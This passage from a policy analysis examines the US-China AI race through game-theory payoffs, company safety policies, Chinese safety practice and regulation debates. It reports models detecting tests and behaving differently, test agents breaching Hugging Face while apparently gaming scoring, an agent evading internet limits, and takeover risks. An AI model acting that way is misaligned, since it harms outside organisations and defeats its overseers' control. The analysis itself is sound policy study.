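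One reader of the post objected that leaders don't weigh these outcomes on behalf of humanity. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing may personally value winning enormously and accept a risk that would be absurd for the country. (A young citizen with the same hope could afford to wait longer for a safer system.)

### When the two sides see the risk differently

The games so far assume that both states see the same risk. Suppose instead that *L* is 0.2 and the true risk is 40 percent if either state races. Beijing knows this, but Washington thinks a lone racer brings a risk of only 20 percent. Washington believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races, and Beijing's best response is to race too, even though it judges the risk correctly. The result is the same with the countries swapped. A smaller mistake would also be enough, because Washington would race if it put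 a lone racer's risk anywhere below 38 percent.

Two equally worried states can fail in the same way if each knows the true risk but suspects the other of being complacent. Private briefings that convinced both governments would therefore not be enough, because each would also need to know that the other was convinced.

A high value of losing protects against this problem. With *L* at 0.8 and the original risks, a worried state holds back even if its rival races. But a state that saw no danger would still race, since it would expect 0.98 from racing alone, compared with 0.9 from mutual restraint.

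Rendall and colleagues connect such disagreements with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for all. This can happen even if none of them is reckless. If two developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 19 percent, and with five developers it would be 41 percent.

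The two governments seem almost certain to disagree honestly about how risky AI is. American national security practitioners gave very different estimates of the chance that AI would operate outside human control. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If experts within one country or one field disagree this much, two rival governments are unlikely to reach the same estimate by themselves.

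### When the warning comes late

Better evidence could make the estimates converge, but it might not arrive until the race is well under way. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. Developers could therefore believe for a long time that a dangerous model is safe.

Suppose both states race because they think it is fairly safe, and learn the true risks only after one has pulled ahead. As long as they move at the same pace, fast or slow, the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning. If the leader slows down alone, the follower draws level. With *L* at 0.2 and the original risks, the outcomes are:

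| | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0.874 | 0.266 |
| Both keep racing | 0.552 | 0.168 |
| Only the leader slows down | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Both states would rather slow down together than keep racing. But if the leader slows down, the follower can nearly double its payoff, from 0.266 to 0.48, by continuing to race. The leader expects this, so it keeps racing too. Before either was ahead, breaking an agreement would have raised a state's payoff by only 29 percent, from 0.57 to 0.736. A late warning can therefore give the leader good reason to propose a slowdown and the follower good reason to refuse. The situation in late 2026 was somewhat similar. Executives of leading American companies called for a slower pace and senior Chinese AI figures rejected the idea, though they gave other reasons.

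Warnings also don't help a developer that can't stop. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point in *Against racing to AGI* with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, which is the most capable AI it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built so far. Tests can show that the frontier is about to leave the safety range, but the developer then has to stop work. If racing carries a 40 percent risk of disaster and tests would give warning of half the disasters, a developer that obeys every warning cuts its risk to 20 percent, while one that feels unable to stop stays at 40 percent, however good its tests are.

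### Building a lead to spend on safety

Some people think the risk of losing control is a reason to race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He wanted the United States to get well ahead of China and then, if necessary, "cash in" part of the lead by doing extra work on alignment during the intelligence explosion. He thought Washington could also use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime. Ben Buchanan has a similar plan to build a lead and use it for safety.

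The late-warning example shows why this could work. The leader in that example kept racing because it would have lost its whole advantage by slowing down alone. If a longer lead left it with a 70 percent chance of winning even after it slowed down, slowing down would be worth 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.608, compared with 0.552 for racing. Slowing down is the better choice if that chance is above about 61 percent. Aschenbrenner and Buchanan can add that a country in second place can't make the world much safer by slowing down, because it doesn't control the most dangerous system.

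But the United States has to race to build the lead, and doing so is risky even if it later uses the lead well. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that it would. They say Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. A leader that believed the dominance claim would also be tempted to keep its whole lead, because even a small chance of being overtaken would seem intolerable. Buchanan's plan therefore works best for a government that has little fear of losing, and such a government has less reason to race.

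The plan also requires China to wait while the United States extends its lead. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumed that Beijing would not start a preventive war, and that Washington could then either intimidate it into accepting a safety regime or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They call this a tall order, which seems too mild given that China has nuclear weapons.

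### Getting democracies there first

Amodei's case for a lead is about who should hold power. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep its adversaries from getting the key technology. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its rivals would eventually decide they were better off joining the coalition than fighting it.

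Aschenbrenner also wanted democracies to win because he feared that superintelligence could keep a totalitarian government in power permanently. Rendall and colleagues accept that this fear is reasonable, since superintelligence could be extraordinarily good at coercion and manipulation. If such a government came to rule the world and never fell, *L* could be close to 0 for everyone living under it.

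However, Rendall and colleagues also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in the United States. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that three dangers follow from the racers' own assumptions: damage to liberal democracy, war between great powers, and loss of control. They argue that an AI strong enough to give one country a decisive military advantage is also strong enough to make a race for it extremely dangerous.

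A low *L* can also justify a very high risk of disaster. Suppose a state could either concede a safe victory to its rival or be sure of finishing first by taking a risk *r* of disaster. It would take the risk whenever *r* was less than 1 − *L*, so at *L* = 0.2 it would accept a risk of up to 80 percent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear this kind of reasoning, although two of them had told Americans that they must win. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

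If disaster means human extinction, an *L* of 0.2 is hard to defend. The physicist Arthur Compton at first preferred even Nazi slavery to risking extinction. Somebody who set *L* at 0.99 would accept at most a 1 percent risk of extinction to win. Aschenbrenner's side would answer that past tyrannies ended and this one might not. That is a serious reply, but it works only if the rest of the dominance claim is true. If the losing country could still defend itself or catch up later, its people would not be choosing between racing and permanent tyranny.

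### Whether safety research needs faster AI

Another argument for speed is that researchers can't learn to control advanced AI without having it. Results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, and strong models could do much of the safety research themselves. *Against racing to AGI* presents this as one of the better arguments for racing. If the argument is right, a country that slows its AI development also slows the research that would make AI safe.

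Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that time with each generation of models also matters. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation before a more capable one replaces it. A race also draws people and chips away from safety, so less safety research gets done at every level of capability. Their argument seems stronger, because researchers may well need advanced models but can study them without immediately building the next ones.

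Alignment would also remove only one of the five dangers that *Against racing to AGI* lists: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a gradual breakdown of society under repeated shocks, and a gradual handover of power to AI by competing people. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Better alignment techniques would do little to prevent a war over AI or to stop people from voluntarily giving away their power. Those problems need laws, agreements and institutional changes, and a race leaves less time to make them.

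The five risks may not be independent, though. The paper notes that AI that is easier to control may also be easier to misuse, so reducing one risk could increase another.

### Whether racing makes war more likely

Sarah Kreps argues, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that faster AGI development could make relations between states more stable. On this view, the years before AGI are dangerous because rivals have to guess what is coming, so racing might shorten the dangerous period by giving them clarity sooner.

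Rendall and colleagues expect the opposite. They see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. Confusion could lead to war. Inspectors can't count AI the way they count missiles, so each side may overrate its own strength and expect to win. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. A country that was falling behind might also let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons because people would take too long. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to allow retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead, is a partial precedent.

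Rushing through an uncertain period is useful only if the period after it is more certain. Kreps's argument would therefore be more convincing if AGI arrived as a visible event after which everyone knew what AI systems each side had. But the ability of AI systems may still be hard to measure after they reach AGI, and an intelligence explosion would make any measurement out of date within weeks.

### Whether the rival would race anyway

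Supporters of racing can concede most of these dangers and reply that China will create them regardless. Holding back alone is the worst outcome in every version of the game except the one where losing is tolerable. Supporters can therefore argue that a country that can't prevent a race may as well try to win it.

Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, answered this argument in *Time* magazine in 2023. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but someone may start to run because he thinks a neighbour is about to run less carefully than he would. If the ice breaks, it makes no difference who was in front. Her comparison fits the stag hunt, in which each person's best move depends on what the others do, but it leaves out the racers' main worry, that whoever reaches the shore first might keep the rest from landing.

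Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't the best choice even for a selfish country. They begin with the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, holding back alone 0 and a mutual race 2. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because they doubt that winning would bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

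This is true only in the strict sense. On these numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, since it gives the same 3 against a restrained rival and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. The argument therefore needs a further benefit, such as joint safety research, to make mutual restraint worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to bring such benefits, and they ask readers not to take the exact numbers seriously. Even then, the dilemma would only become a stag hunt, where each country still needs to trust the other to hold back.

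Their better argument is that a rival's choice isn't fixed. A country that races makes its rival more likely to race, by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what, because no government is in that situation. In the table's stag hunt, a government might be able to lower the chance of its rival racing from 20 percent to 5 percent by holding back. It would then get 0.55 on average, compared with 0.51 if it raced and the chance stayed at 20 percent.

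Supporters of racing can fairly reply that American restraint might not change China's behaviour. But a government can test this by holding back for a few months and watching what its rival does. If it sees no change, it can start racing again, though it will have lost part of its lead. A government that races all the way to superintelligence can't go back and find out whether its rival would have stopped.

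## Whether competition has lowered safety standards

In theory, competitors in a race take fewer precautions than they would alone. It is harder to show that AI companies have done this, because a company may also weaken its safety rules because they cost too much, annoy customers or don't work.

A convincing case would show that a developer or government lowered a safety standard it had met or promised to meet, that a rival's earlier actions had put it under pressure, and that the rival was a reason for the decision, according to the people who made it or to documents.

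This test will miss some lapses, because a company that never planned a safety check cannot be caught dropping it. It can also raise false alarms, because companies can blame competition for lapses it did not cause. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, warn that a race can put real pressure on laboratories or give "a convenient alibi" to those that neglect safety anyway.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

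OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could do severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability, which are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it, and if it reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI needs them during development too.

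The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove it. These last conditions are meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

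The clause explicitly ties OpenAI's safety standards to its rivals' behaviour, but it does not lower them by itself. It also has a sensible rationale, since strong safeguards on one model do less good when criminals can use an equally capable model that has hardly any. The clause still drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025).

The conditions could still allow safeguards to weaken across the industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of criminals' requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50 percent. Most criminals would use the rival's model. OpenAI could then drop to 60 percent, remain more protective than the rival and fairly say that it had hardly increased the overall risk. Every other careful developer could do the same. If the rival later fixed its model, criminals would still have several others that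 let through 40 percent of their requests.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking AI's ability to persuade. According to Fortune, this made previously mandatory testing for disinformation that could undermine democracy voluntary. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that society as a whole would have to solve many of the problems. It also said it still banned using its products for political manipulation. The change lowered a safety standard, but OpenAI did not mention a rival, so this case doesn't show that competition was the cause.

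The reports of shortened testing are harder to judge, because an automated test that takes a day may be as good as a manual one that takes a month. According to The Decoder, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives".

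Some tests can't go faster, though. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models would help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Frequent releases can therefore leave developers knowing less about the models they sell, even if they don't cancel any tests. Competition is probably one reason for the frequent releases, since the leading developers keep overtaking one another. But OpenAI attributed its pace to technical advances, and a company without rivals would also want to sell its improvements quickly.

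### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first of its kind. The company described it as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

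Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

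Anthropic lowered a standard and gave competition as the reason, though it did so before any rival had forced it to. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals did not, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. This counts against the simplest account, in which one company lowers its standards and others follow. But it fits the theoretical models fairly well, because the teams in them choose their precautions according to what they expect their rivals to do. A test that requires a rival to act first may therefore be too strict.

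Competition wasn't the only reason. Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, so it could not point to a crossing to persuade other companies and governments to act. Some of the safeguards for future models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND considers it "currently not possible" to stop top-priority hacking operations by the most capable states. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

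Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", in which the government had come to put competitiveness and growth first. Competition may therefore have affected the decision through both Anthropic's fear of being left behind and the government's reluctance to make everyone follow the same rules.

Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its plans for more capable models. It had promised security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing its weights, and it turned this promise into a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund also point to a change in the threshold for automated AI research. The old threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic had promised to show at that point that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years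 of AI progress into one. That will probably come later, and Anthropic no longer promises to make the same case when it does.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic had therefore made allowance for competition in the policy 16 months before it dropped the pledge.

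Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if its rivals are careful or if it is clearly ahead. The two policies might have much the same result if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing. But Anthropic admits that it often won't know, and in those cases the new policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place, while the old one would have kept the strong ones.

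The promise to delay when ahead is also narrow. It applies only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and only while Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic can stop delaying once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead, so the promise would rarely apply in a close race. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

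The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, which made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He credits the company with admitting it in advance. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think an honest, weaker policy was better than a strict one Anthropic wouldn't follow. They had already doubted Anthropic would really pause. Even so, thezvi's complaint about trust is serious, because mutual restraint depends on promises that rivals believe.

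Eleven other companies have adopted policies like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's change to its policy as an excuse to weaken their own. If a company did so and cited Anthropic, that case would meet all three parts of the test.

Competition has also raised standards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, according to Anthropic. In the new version, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could introduce at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. A race to the top is therefore plausible for precautions that are easy to adopt, but much less likely for those that would delay a model by months.

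### When companies stopped anyway

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that its own models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. This finding doesn't establish that OpenAI had been rushing, let alone that a rival was the reason. A record of engineers skipping a check on the test environment to meet a launch date would be evidence of haste. The attack showed that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but companies also make mistakes when they aren't rushing.

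Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

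OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up with their development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argued that developers can change the size of the risk, partly by being "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to do this nine months earlier, but was evidently still willing to do it.

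In making these decisions, both companies gave up time or sales while rivals were close behind, which suggests that competitors in a race can sometimes slow down. But the pauses in training followed incidents, so they are better evidence that the companies respond to failures than that they prevent them. Pausing releases is also a smaller sacrifice than pausing research, since a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

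Caution may also cost companies less than the theoretical models assume. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its pause. A single day's trading is weak evidence, and some investors may have concluded that a model too dangerous to release must be very powerful. The article also reports growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that employees at both companies were worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely. Such pressure from critics and employees counteracts pressure from rivals, and the theoretical models leave it out.

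### American rivals and Chinese ones

OpenAI's clause on rivals refers to "another frontier AI developer" and Anthropic's to "competitors"; neither names China. If Anthropic paused, American companies would overtake it long before Chinese ones did, so it would probably have faced much the same pressure to weaken its pledge if China had no AI industry.

Chinese developers could also lower American standards by releasing open-weight models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model, so it can be dangerous without being the best in the world. If one reached OpenAI's High level in hacking, OpenAI could invoke the clause that lets it lower its own safeguards, even if OpenAI's best model was months ahead.

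Under its policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety only if all those that have a highly capable frontier model, or are about to have one, can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. A single laboratory that couldn't make that case, whether Chinese or American, would release Anthropic from the promise.

Companies mention China more readily when they address the government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to officials about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". A reader who looked only at such submissions would overestimate how much competition with China, rather than with other American companies, determines what American developers do about safety.

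### Safety practice in China

For years, most developers in China seem to have published little about safety. In a column on their recent progress, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report with only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31. A missing report leaves outsiders unable to check whether a model was tested, but it doesn't prove that nobody tested it, and some of the releases may have been minor versions.

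This is poor evidence that the race lowered standards in China, because a rate that low leaves little room for a fall. The race might have kept standards from rising, but by late 2026 several companies were raising them:

- **Tencent** published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests for the most serious risks. It was the first major Chinese AI company to do this.
- **DeepSeek** commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
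- **Moonshot** reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- **Zhipu** carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and then released its weights in stages.
- **Alibaba** added new safeguards to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

Moonshot's decision is perhaps the most impressive, because it made the product less capable. Alibaba's is harder to interpret, since a company may keep its best model closed just to charge for it. Zhipu's reviews didn't make GLM-5.3 harmless, as Epoch AI's working attacks on Firefox showed.

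The examples come from an opinion column, and a few prominent releases are weak evidence about the hundreds of smaller ones. Still, these companies added precautions during a price war at home and while trying to catch up with the United States, so fierce competition and rising standards can evidently coexist. One likely reason is that their models had become capable enough to be dangerous, so there was more to test. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University examined five leading open-weight models and found that some of the basic conditions for losing human control were already present.

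Thorbecke adds a political reason. The Communist Party is obsessed with control, so it has little interest in machines nobody can control, even though its officials dismiss American concerns as fearmongering. She thinks the recent progress weakens the American argument that China makes a slowdown impossible, although she doubts it will be enough.

### What experts expect from competition

Corporate documents contain only what companies choose to write down. Expert opinion is another source. In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 people who study AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the survey's three rounds.

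The study covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush to gain an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts rated the severity of the risks in their own fields and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took extra precautions, then assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

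| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without extra precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

These are opinions, and the figures look more precise than they are. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a bad cyberattack might cause without killing anybody. The risks also overlap, so adding the rows of the table together would be a mistake. If a company rushed out a model that terrorists then used to make a weapon, the disaster would fit at least three rows.

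The experts expected precautions to cut the risk from competition by 58 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the other three risks. That suggests they think governments and companies can do something about the race. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few extra tests.

Each expert, whatever their field, also named the three risks that worried them most. Competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common answers. Perhaps many experts see competition as a cause of other dangers and named those instead.

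Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, said in the press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) that because AI is so competitive, "labs and governments have limited incentives to slow down or invest sufficiently in safety". He thinks laws and treaties may therefore become necessary. The survey is evidence that many experts expect this, but it did not cover whether standards had already fallen, and the experts answered before Anthropic dropped its pledge and before the pauses of 2026.

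### The race as an argument against regulation

If competition makes companies less careful, a law that binds all of them is an obvious remedy. Some opponents of such laws cite the race between countries. They argue that rules slow American companies down, that slower companies might lose to China, and that losing would be worse than whatever the rules prevent.

This argument has already influenced federal policy. Arbel and Tokson point out that when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, he removed basic safety reporting requirements for companies. A few days later he told officials to change policies that might hold AI back. Vice President Vance has said that if the United States paused for safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, expects military AI to be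 a race in which "speed wins", and in its strategy his department accepts imperfect alignment in order to move fast.

The revocation of Biden's AI rules is stronger evidence than most of the cases involving companies, because the government lowered a standard and officials linked their policy to a foreign rival. Still, an administration that dislikes regulation might have scrapped the rules even without a race, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 can't have prompted the decision because it came on the same day. But competition with China had been under way for years, and it at least helped the administration justify the revocation.

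The proposed moratorium on state AI laws is the clearest example of the argument in use. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The head of an industry association called the moratorium "important in the race against China". A technology lobbyist said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to out-innovate China rather than "saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

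The lobbyist had a reasonable point that complying with fifty different sets of state rules could take companies a good deal of time without making anybody safer. But that would be true without any competition from China, and Congress could solve the problem with one national standard, as strict as it liked. A ban on state laws with no national standard to replace them would remove the states' safety rules along with the confusion.

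### The case against sacrificing regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that giving up safety rules would not bring the national security that supporters promise. He reaches this conclusion without claiming that the race is imaginary. In his view this policy, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that moving faster makes the country safer.

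Abiri argues against the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. He thinks it foolish to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears in months. But percentages on public tests understate the gap, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Abiri also confuses a single advantage with the lead as a whole. China soon catches up with any given American model, but by then American companies have built a better one, and they have stayed about seven months ahead on average since 2023. A supporter of deregulation could say that American companies keep this lead by moving fast. Abiri's point holds if a seven-month lead brings little lasting power, as the weak version of the dominance claim implies.

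He is more persuasive about the burden of regulation. He writes that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and that clear rules spare them uncertainty about when they might be liable. He compares AI with cars, where environmental standards did not destroy the industry and, he says, helped create Tesla and BYD. The comparison is limited, because people want to buy electric cars, whereas months of testing for a rare catastrophe produce nothing to sell. Defenders of a law requiring such testing should admit that it would slow developers down.

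The rules that governments have passed seem much less burdensome. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act have started to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund note that California also requires quarterly reports on those risks. Anthropic and other large developers were already publishing such risk policies voluntarily. To comply with the European law, OpenAI wrote a second policy that overlaps with its first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company's own practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. Reporting requirements like these are unlikely to decide the race between the US and China.

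Abiri's third argument is that weak rules make a country less secure. In the near term, he writes, they leave it exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, they could let small groups use AI to design biological weapons, and eventually they could lead governments to deploy AGI that nobody can control. If both countries abandon safety rules to get ahead, both become more vulnerable, which is why his title echoes "mutually assured destruction."

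American rules don't bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models will spread dangerous abilities anyway. Supporters of deregulation can use this as an argument against the rules, but the Chinese models arrive months after the American ones. During those months, rules on American companies cover most of the world's most dangerous AI, and defenders can use the time to prepare. The argument is also weaker for loss of control, because the fact that a Chinese company might have lost control of its model a year later does little to offset the harm if an American company loses control of its own.

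### Whether governments have stopped regulating

If the race were lowering safety standards, governments should be repealing safety rules and passing few new ones. The US federal government fits this description fairly well. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that discussions of safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. Trump has since cited the US lead over China as his reason for opposing a slower pace of AI development.

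State laws do not fit the claim that competition has lowered safety standards. Congress never enacted the moratorium on state AI laws, even though its supporters said that American victory was at stake. California passed SB 53 in 2025, although it is home to most of the leading AI companies and had plenty of economic reasons not to regulate them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

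But the race may have influenced what these laws contain. They mostly require developers to explain their precautions and let them decide how strict to be. After California passed its law, Anthropic published a policy that withdrew its pledge to pause. A law that set a maximum acceptable risk would have made that much harder. Nobody can say whether legislators would have passed such a law if they had not feared slowing down American companies, since many new technologies start with light rules for reasons unrelated to China.

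China has introduced new AI rules during the race, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the view that a competing country can't regulate AI. In July 2026 it restricted AI services that imitate human companions, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some of their products in response. In September it published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which adds loss of control to its list of risks. Chinese officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the entire life cycle of AI, according to Thorbecke.

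Not all of this shows that Beijing would accept slower progress for the sake of safety. The framework is a policy document, and the new legislation is only a plan. Rules on artificial companions govern what people may use, which matters to a government that wants to control its society, but they hardly restrict the training of more powerful models. China may therefore be strict about consumer products but permissive about frontier research. A rule that made DeepSeek or Zhipu delay a model it was ready to release would be better evidence.

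## What could slow the race and what each way requires

To slow the whole race, a measure has to make speeding up less rewarding or give competitors better reason to believe their rivals are holding back too. A rule that forced DeepSeek or Zhipu to delay a finished model would slow only that company. Proposals range from pledges among companies to threats of sabotage.

### Pledges among companies

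A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, but the leading developers all keep their positions if they slow down equally. AI company employees took up this idea in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

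Outside testers often see a model only shortly before its release. Evaluators embedded in a company could also examine models that the company is still training or uses only internally, including any that do AI research. The evaluators don't slow development themselves, but they could show each company whether the others were keeping a later promise to slow down. They would need access to the most powerful unreleased models and freedom to report bad news. If a company could dismiss its evaluators or decide what they publish, their reports would give its rivals little reassurance.

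Coordinating the pace itself is harder because every company gains if the others slow down and gains more if it doesn't slow down too. A company could protect itself by signing a pledge that takes effect only once all its rivals have signed. Suppose there are five leading developers and each is 90 percent likely to sign, independently of the others. The chance that all five sign is only 59 percent. A pledge that needs four signatures would take effect 92 percent of the time, but a fifth company that stayed out could then overtake the others. If they went at half speed, it would close a two-month gap in four months.

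American competition law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products closely resembles one. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court reasoned that making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

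Each company can still decide on its own to slow down, and joint safety research is much less likely to cause antitrust trouble than an agreement on a common pace. Companies that want such an agreement could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to their plan, or ask Congress for an exemption. A law that bound every developer would avoid the antitrust problem and also deal with free riders, but Trump opposes slowing down.

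Support for slowing the race may be growing within the industry. Alexandr Wang, who once advertised that America must win the AI war, is now Meta's chief AI officer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he wrote in November that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to avoid a "handover" of society to AI. But an essay is weaker evidence of support than a delayed model would be, because it requires Meta to give up much less.

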